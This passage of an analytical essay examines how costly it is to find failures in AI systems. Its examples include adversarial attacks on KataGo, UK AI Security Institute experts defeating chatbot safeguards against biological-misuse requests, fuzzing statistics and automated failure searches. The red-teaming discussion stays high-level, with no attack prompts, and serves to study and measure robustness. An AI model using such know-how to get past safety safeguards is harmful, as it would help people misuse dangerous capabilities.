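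Later work has made the known attacks less effective. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, the new design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. This test used only old attacks, which earlier repairs had also withstood, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to train a new attacker against this design.

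KataGo's training site lists a larger series of networks that began in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. It also lists a very strong new network from April 2026. The costs in the table therefore apply to versions that are at least two years old.

### Expert hours against chatbot safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows a much steeper rise in the time attackers need. The institute, a government body, has experts try to get past the safeguards that keep chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. It compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the later model's, about 40 times as long.

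Two measurements are little evidence of a trend, and these two don't cover quite the same work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours included developing a new attack. Part of the increase therefore comes from having to discover a new weakness instead of looking up a known one.

Even a longer series would be a weak guide to models' failures on tasks that humans find easy. An attacker's prompt is not an ordinary task, and the institute checks whether the model gave a forbidden answer, not whether people would have handled the same prompt correctly. The institute also looks for attacks that work across many requests, which are harder to find than a single question that a model gets wrong.

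The hours an expert needs can also rise without any change in the model's general ability. Companies add separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers, and an attacker has to get past those as well. The institute found that the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into them. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. An expert could also need much longer to defeat the same model's safeguards on biological misuse than on other forbidden subjects.

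The institute has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, just as the Go researchers beat every version of KataGo they attacked. The main difference is how much work it takes to find the next failure. The companies' added layers made the search about 40 times as long, whereas KataGo's developers repaired the ring weakness twice and the next attack took no more extra computing than the last.

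A likely reason is that a company can block a whole category of requests from outside the model, whereas KataGo's developers relied on the network to generalize from examples. The closest thing to an outside filter in Go was the rule against passing early, which stopped the passing attack completely without changing the network. The rule also created a new weakness, because passing is the right move in some positions. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker that learned to set up such positions, and it beat the program with the rule but lost to the program without it.

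## What a rising or flat cost would show

When crowdworkers, puzzle-makers and expert attackers searched for failures between 2019 and 2026, their costs rose in some cases and barely changed in others. Neither pattern is easy to interpret, because costs can rise while thousands of failures remain, and can stay flat while models improve if the searchers improve just as fast.

If each attempt independently has probability *p* of making the model fail, finding a failure takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, or 50 when *p* is 2 percent. At that *p*, a searcher still has an 18 percent chance of finding a failure within ten attempts and a 13 percent chance of needing more than 100, so the effort behind one famous failure is weak evidence of *p*. After 25 failures, the measured average is typically off by about 20 percent, and after 100 by about 10 percent.

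A search that finds no failures sets only an upper limit on *p*, the chance that an attempt finds one. If someone makes *n* attempts without a failure, *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. So 300 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a model that fails once in 100.

All this treats *p* as constant. In a search for new failures, *p* changes because a searcher can't count the same failure twice and developers may fix it. How fast *p* changes depends on how many failures there are and how common each one is.

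### Three ways failures could be supplied

The simplest possibility is that a model has a finite number of kinds of elementary failure, so each new kind takes more attempts to find as fewer remain. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and every attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting each one. The first attempt then has a 10 percent chance of finding a failure, so finding the first takes about ten attempts. When only *r* kinds remain, finding the next takes 1,000/*r* attempts. Finding the first 50 kinds takes about 690 attempts, and finding the last ten takes about 2,900.

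Software testers have long used models of this type. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes a method that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988 for deciding when to release a program. In their model, the program starts with a fixed but unknown number of bugs, and the count of bugs found levels off. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, takes a similar view of security flaws. Its 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered* says that "the defects are finite" and that AI will finally let defenders find them all.

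A second possibility is a long tail, in which searchers soon find the common failures but many rare ones remain. Suppose 90 kinds of failure each come up once in 1,000 attempts and another 10,000 kinds each come up once in a million. The total chance of a failure on each attempt is again 10 percent, so finding the first failure again takes ten attempts on average. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, an essay from the security company AISLE, argues that software bugs follow this pattern. According to the essay, bugs are finite, but nobody is close to finding them all, because every better tool exposes a new tail of bugs that older tools could not reach.

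Finally, the pool may keep refilling, because new models can bring new failures and new kinds of task can reveal existing ones. Suppose the pool holds 100 kinds, as in the first example, but after every 1,000 attempts developers release a model that repairs the kinds already found and introduces just as many new ones. Each release then brings the pool back to 100 kinds. Mozilla mentions a similar risk for browsers, where AI-written code could make bugs more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

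The table shows the average number of kinds left and the approximate cost of the next new one.

| Attempts so far | Finite pool | Long tail | Refilled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 left, 10 attempts | 10,090 left, 10 attempts | 100 left, 10 attempts |
| 1,000 | 37 left, 27 attempts | 10,023 left, 23 attempts | 37 left, 27 attempts (10 after the release) |
| 3,000 | 5 left, 200 attempts | 9,974 left, 69 attempts | 37 left, 27 attempts (10 after the release) |

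A rise in cost is not enough to show that few failures remain, because the cost rises in both the finite pool and the long tail. After 1,000 attempts the two costs are nearly the same, although the finite pool has 37 kinds of failure left and the long tail has more than 10,000. After 3,000 attempts, the cost in the long tail has climbed from 10 to 69. A searcher who saw that climb could easily conclude that failures were running out, since the cost in the finite pool also reaches 69, after about 1,900 attempts.

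In the refilled pool, the number of attempts needed to find a failure rises during each round and drops back at each release, so the average for each round stays flat at about 16. If each release only partly refills the pool, with 20 new kinds, the number at the start of each round goes from 10 to 18 to 24 and eventually levels off near 32. Failures would then end up about a third as common as they were at first, but someone who watched only three rounds would expect them to disappear.

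In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove that the chance of the next attempt revealing a new kind of failure can never go up if the system, the way of choosing test inputs and the rule for what counts as new all stay fixed. This holds for both the finite pool and the long tail, so we should expect the cost to rise within a search of one model whether it has a handful of failures left or a million. The informative comparison is between two models that the same people search in the same way.

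People's costs can fall as they search because they learn and change how they choose inputs, which breaks the assumption that inputs are chosen in a fixed way. Releasing a new model also breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of success could change arbitrarily between attempts, past attempts would provide no information about the next one. A long record of attempts against last year's model is therefore a poor guide to this year's, unless someone searches both.

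### Counting what turned up only once

Searchers can do better than watch the cost rise if they also record how often each kind of failure comes up. The method dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that they needed to estimate the probability of an event that had never yet occurred. The Good–Turing estimate is

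**chance that the next attempt finds a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ attempts so far**

If many kinds of task appear only once in a sample, the search was still finding new kinds when it ended. Once nearly every kind has appeared several times, few common kinds can be missing.

In the invented examples, this works only after a long search. After 1,000 attempts, a searcher would have seen about 37 kinds exactly once in the finite pool and 43 in the long tail. Luck alone moves these counts by about five either way, so the searcher could not tell which case applied. After 3,000 attempts, the counts would differ clearly, at about 15 and 43. Dividing them by 3,000 gives the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind, which is 0.5 percent in the finite pool and 1.4 percent in the long tail. Finding the next new kind would therefore take about 200 and 69 attempts respectively, as in the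 table.

The estimate predicts how much searching the next find will take, not how many kinds are left, which is much harder to determine. A standard formula from ecology, due to Anne Chao, estimates the number left by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. In the finite pool it gives about five, which is correct. In the long tail, the searcher would have seen about 43 kinds once and 20 twice, so the formula gives 46, but the true number is 9,974. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to situations that a machine-learning system has never met, notes that Chao's formula provides only a lower bound. If ten thousand kinds of failure each occur once in a million attempts, a sample of 3,000 attempts will miss nearly all of them.

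The Good–Turing estimate comes with a guarantee, but a weak one for rare events. According to a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), with probability at least 1 − γ the error after *N* attempts is no more than

**1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)**

With 3,000 attempts and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 9 percentage points, far too wide to tell 0.5 percent from 1.4 percent. With 100,000 attempts, it is still 1.6 points. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, which has to cover the worst possible mix of common and rare kinds.

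Li and colleagues studied the same quantity in real failures of AI systems, using 5,001 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. AI judges picked out the failures, and software grouped them into 538 kinds. As the researchers drew sessions at random, the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure fell slowly, from around 15 percent to below 10 percent. Finding a new kind therefore took about 7 sessions at first and a little over 10 later. This slow rise looks more like the long tail than a small pool. At most 1,033 sessions contained a failure, so each kind appeared less than twice on average.

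The way searchers group failures affects this result, because finer categories make more failures count as new. In an extreme case constructed by Li and colleagues, 5 percent of sessions fail and every failure counts as a new kind, so the cost stays at 20 sessions per new kind forever. A flat cost can therefore mean that the supply of new kinds of failure is endless, or only that the searchers never treat two failures as the same.

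People looking for human-easy tasks have mostly discarded those that repeat earlier finds, though repeats are as useful as new tasks for estimating what remains to be found. A benchmark builder has no use for a tenth question that works by the same trick, and ARC Prize's studio rejected games that were too similar to earlier ones.

### The exponential price of the next bug

Software testers have the best record of what happens when people keep searching. One of their main methods is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated bugs as species and a fuzzing run as a survey of them, so that testers could use ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Its central hypothesis was that the rare species already found provide information about those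 not yet found. Böhme tested this on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the estimates were fairly accurate, even though the fuzzer changed its behavior in response to earlier results.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with effort, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so every further bug required exponentially more computing. Adding machines did make it much faster to find known bugs again, and a job that took one machine nearly six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute. Böhme and Falk did not run 512 machines but rescaled the times from smaller runs, assuming that machines share their progress perfectly. Finding a new bug would therefore take more computing than they estimated.

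They illustrate the law with Google, which had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stop finding bugs, so Google rents 100 times as many for a month and finds five more critical ones. An attacker who then wanted another five would need 100 times as many again, or 250 million machines.

The law holds because some kinds of bug are much more common than others. If each kind is half as common as the one before it, and they are found in that order, each find takes twice as many attempts as the last. If the first takes ten attempts, the eleventh takes about 10,000, even if the list of kinds never ends. In the finite pool of 100 equally common kinds, the eleventh takes only 11. The number of attempts therefore rises faster with the unlimited supply, though most people would guess the opposite.

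Böhme and Falk compare searching for bugs to collecting baseball cards, where new cards become harder to get even if all of them are equally common. But the exponential law does not hold when all bugs are equally common or when only one is left. They infer from their measurements that a few real bugs are extremely common and a large number are extremely rare.

Language models may behave similarly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that within one area of use, the number of distinct kinds of failure grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, the cost of finding each new kind would also grow exponentially. The paper says this assumption could be tested by measuring how many kinds appear in larger and larger samples from one fixed use, but that these curves are still missing.

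The exponential law also assumes that the tool stays the same. Practitioners who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk replied that better tools can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude, and Firefox is a later example. Mozilla reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in version 148 of the browser, and that a search with Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in version 150. Firefox had hardly changed between the two searches. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers credited the harness as well as the model, because the harness made the model prove each bug by running a test that triggered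 it.

The April sweep did not find every flaw in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a different model had found 81 more by November. That fits AISLE's view better than the idea that one thorough search would find them all, although some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April.

A programmer can usually correct the faulty lines in a browser and be sure that the bug is gone. Model makers have no such lines to edit, and training a model on a known failure may remove thousands of related failures or, as with KataGo's rings, leave most of them in place. It is therefore harder to predict how many failures will remain after a repair in an AI model than in a browser.

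### What moves the cost when ability stays the same

The Firefox case shows how much a better searcher can change the cost. Several other changes can raise or lower it even when a model's general ability stays the same. The table lists each change with its direction and a search in which it happened or probably did.

| Change | Effect on discovery cost | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers repair published failures | Up for similar failures, little change for others | Classifier for descriptions of injury |
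| Developers improve the harness | Up | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Searchers become more skilled | Down | Hate speech |
| Searchers run short of ideas | Up | Twenty rounds on the same few passages |
| An AI model helps to search | Down | Reading comprehension, against ELECTRA |
| Searchers turn to a new kind of task | Down at first | ARC-AGI-3 at its launch |
| The human bar becomes stricter | Up | Reading comprehension in 2021 |
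| The human bar becomes looser | Down | Two solvers out of ten, for ARC-AGI-2 |
| Searchers may make more attempts at each item | Up, in attempts per failure | Adversarial NLI |

Repair is the easiest of these to mistake for general progress, because the known tricks stop working whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Researchers can tell how far a repair generalizes only by testing the model on tasks unlike the repaired ones.

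A limit on attempts can also hide a rise in cost. Suppose writers must give up on an item after ten attempts, and the researchers report the average number of attempts per item. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of making the model fail, the average is 9.1. If the model improves and the chance falls to 1 percent, the average is 9.6. The reported figure rises by only 5 percent, even though the average number of attempts needed to find a failure has doubled from 50 to 100.

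These changes often happen together and can offset each other. If a new model is half as easy to fool but AI help triples the searchers' success rate, the recorded cost falls by a third. Someone who looked only at the cost would think the new model was worse.

### What automated searches found in 2026

AI help is becoming the normal way to search for these tasks. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, to write questions that a larger version would get wrong. The questions covered properties such as color, number and position, and the training rewarded the small model whenever the larger one answered incorrectly.

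Over four rounds of training, the target's accuracy fell from 86.58 to 65.53 percent, so the number of questions per apparent failure fell from 7.5 to 2.9, even though the target itself had not changed. Earlier in the same study, the error rate rose from 6.7 to 14.7 percent without any training when the researchers gave a question writer eight styles of difficulty to imitate, such as adding a misleading context or combining several conditions.

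Some of those failures may be grading errors. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people took over when its confidence was low. Even when its confidence was high, it agreed with human judges only 88 percent of the time. Grading errors in 12 percent of cases could account for a large part of a 13 percent error rate, but less easily for the rise to 34 percent. However, the questions also became more complicated during training, so the later ones may be harder for people too.

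*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison of old and new models by running the same automated searcher against 12 of them. The searcher is a language model that can search the web and run code. It alternates between exploring new topics and writing variants of questions that have already caused failures. The table shows its results when it started from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

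| Target model | Error rate | Questions per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 1.2 |

Finding questions that the two 2025 models fail costs about one and a half times as much as finding them for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The searcher was the same for all four models, so the increase is real, but it is small. It does not show how the cost of finding human-easy tasks has changed, because Huang and colleagues did not require the questions to be easy for people. The searcher also deliberately returns to topics where a model has failed before, so many of the failures are variations on one weakness. The figures therefore measure the cost of finding another failure, not a new kind of failure.

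The choice of search method can matter more than a year of model progress. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts, using 200 questions per search. Between 1.7 and 10.5 percent of the questions revealed a failure, depending on the transcript and the method. On one transcript, removing the planning step from the search cut that rate from 10.5 to 4.3 percent, a bigger difference than the one between the 2024 and 2025 models in *ProbeLLM*.

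The same study provides a hint about refilling. Weaker OpenAI models failed 51 to 54 percent of the questions that a frontier OpenAI model had failed, while the frontier model failed only 17 to 20 percent of the questions that the weaker ones had failed. If progress only removed failures, the weaker models should have failed nearly everything that the frontier model failed. They passed almost half, which suggests that better models have some failures of their own. Part of this gap is probably luck, because questions chosen because a model failed them once tend to have a lower failure rate when the same model is retested. Asking the frontier model the same questions again would show how large that part is.

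Automated searchers may also be much better at finding more failures of a known kind than at finding new kinds. *MLIP Detective* (2026) used AI agents to look for errors in models that predict the forces between atoms. The agents reliably explored the weaknesses described in a human-written specification but rarely proposed a class of failure outside it. If this is true of AI searchers in general, they will make single failures very cheap to find, but finding new kinds will still depend on human ideas. That would widen the difference Kamradt noticed between finding one-off questions and finding a whole domain.

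### A test that would separate the explanations

A controlled experiment could test whether the models themselves are becoming harder to fool. The same people would search for failures in an older and a newer frontier model during the same weeks, with equal hours and pay for each. Searchers would be randomly assigned a model for each session and not told which one it was. Each model would run in the best general-purpose harness available for it. Because both models would be tested over the same period, practice, better tools and a shortage of ideas would affect both equally.

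The organizers would decide in advance what counts as easy for humans, for example that at least four of five untrained people solve the task. The testers would also try a random sample of the tasks that the models got right. If people also did worse on these tasks as the search went on, the searchers would be drifting toward harder tasks.

Some of the tasks would be familiar kinds, such as grid puzzles and trick questions. People outside the AI companies would invent several other kinds that no developer had seen. Without these, the organizers could not tell general improvement from practice on familiar formats. They would have to finish searching both models before either company could train on the tasks it had seen.

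Searchers would log every attempt, including those the model got right, along with the time it took and the price of running the model. *Where World Models Break* (2026), a study of failures in models that predict how a scene will change, proposes a similar record of the set of candidates, the number of queries, the selection rule, whether competing searches had comparable budgets, and a separate retest with fresh random settings. *MLIP Detective* adds that researchers should measure discovery cost and the share of finds that are confirmed when checked, and compare their results with those of random and expert search.

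To apply the Good–Turing estimate to each model, the organizers would also have to decide which failures are of the same kind. *ProbeAgent* (2026) offers a way to do this for AI agents. It describes what seems to trigger a failure, then writes "sibling tasks" that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or format. If the agent fails these too, the weakness extends beyond one task. Human annotators accepted 90 percent of its descriptions of failures. In the experiment, the people grouping failures should not know which model had failed.

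The size of the search depends on how rare failures are. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in cost, the organizers would need about 50 failures from the older model and 25 from the newer one. If the older model fails on one attempt in 500, that takes 25,000 attempts per model for each kind of task. At a minute per attempt, six kinds of task and two models would take 5,000 hours, or $100,000 at $20 an hour. ARC Prize's testers earned about that much in total for trying the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Differences between searchers would increase the number of attempts needed, but having the same people attack both models would remove much of this effect.

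Checking the failures would cost extra, though AI judges could do part of the work. Li and colleagues simulated how many sessions it would take to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure had fallen below 10 percent. It took about 3,045 sessions when people labeled every one. When an AI judge did the labeling and people checked a random sample of its work, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 human labels. The AI judge is worth using when running a session costs much less than having a person label it.

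The hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Familiar kinds of task | Unseen kinds, early in the search | Unseen kinds, late in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaggedness is transient | Newer model costs more | Newer model costs more | Newer model still costs more |
| Jaggedness lasts because rare failures remain | Newer model costs more | Newer model costs more | Both cost about the same |
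| Jaggedness lasts because new failures keep arriving | Newer model costs more | Both cost about the same | Both cost about the same |

A short search could not distinguish between the first two rows. Suppose the older model is the one in the long-tail example, with 90 common kinds of failure and 10,000 rare ones. If progress removes all the common kinds and none of the rare ones, finding the first failure takes 10 attempts with the older model and 100 with the newer one. If progress instead makes every kind ten times rarer, it again takes 10 attempts with the older model and 100 with the newer one.

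The difference appears only after the searchers have used up the common failures. After 20,000 attempts against each model, finding the next new failure takes about 100 more attempts with the older model in both cases. With the newer model, it takes about 100 if all the rare failures remain, but about 450, rising toward 1,000 as the search continues, if every kind has become rarer. The experiment already needs 25,000 attempts, which would be enough to see this.

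The column for familiar tasks is the same under every hypothesis, because developers have had the time and motive to work on them. Most existing records concern familiar tasks. Results could also differ among the unseen kinds. If tasks with pictures cost the same to find for both models, while tasks with text cost far more to find for the newer one, jaggedness would be lasting in vision and fading in language, and a single average would hide that difference.

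Comparing two models shows only one step of a trend, so the organizers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation. They would also have to invent new kinds of task each time, since developers could prepare their models for the old ones once the results came out. The time this takes, and the number of proposed kinds that turn out to be too easy for the models, would be another measure of discovery cost, and the hardest one to reduce with more computing.
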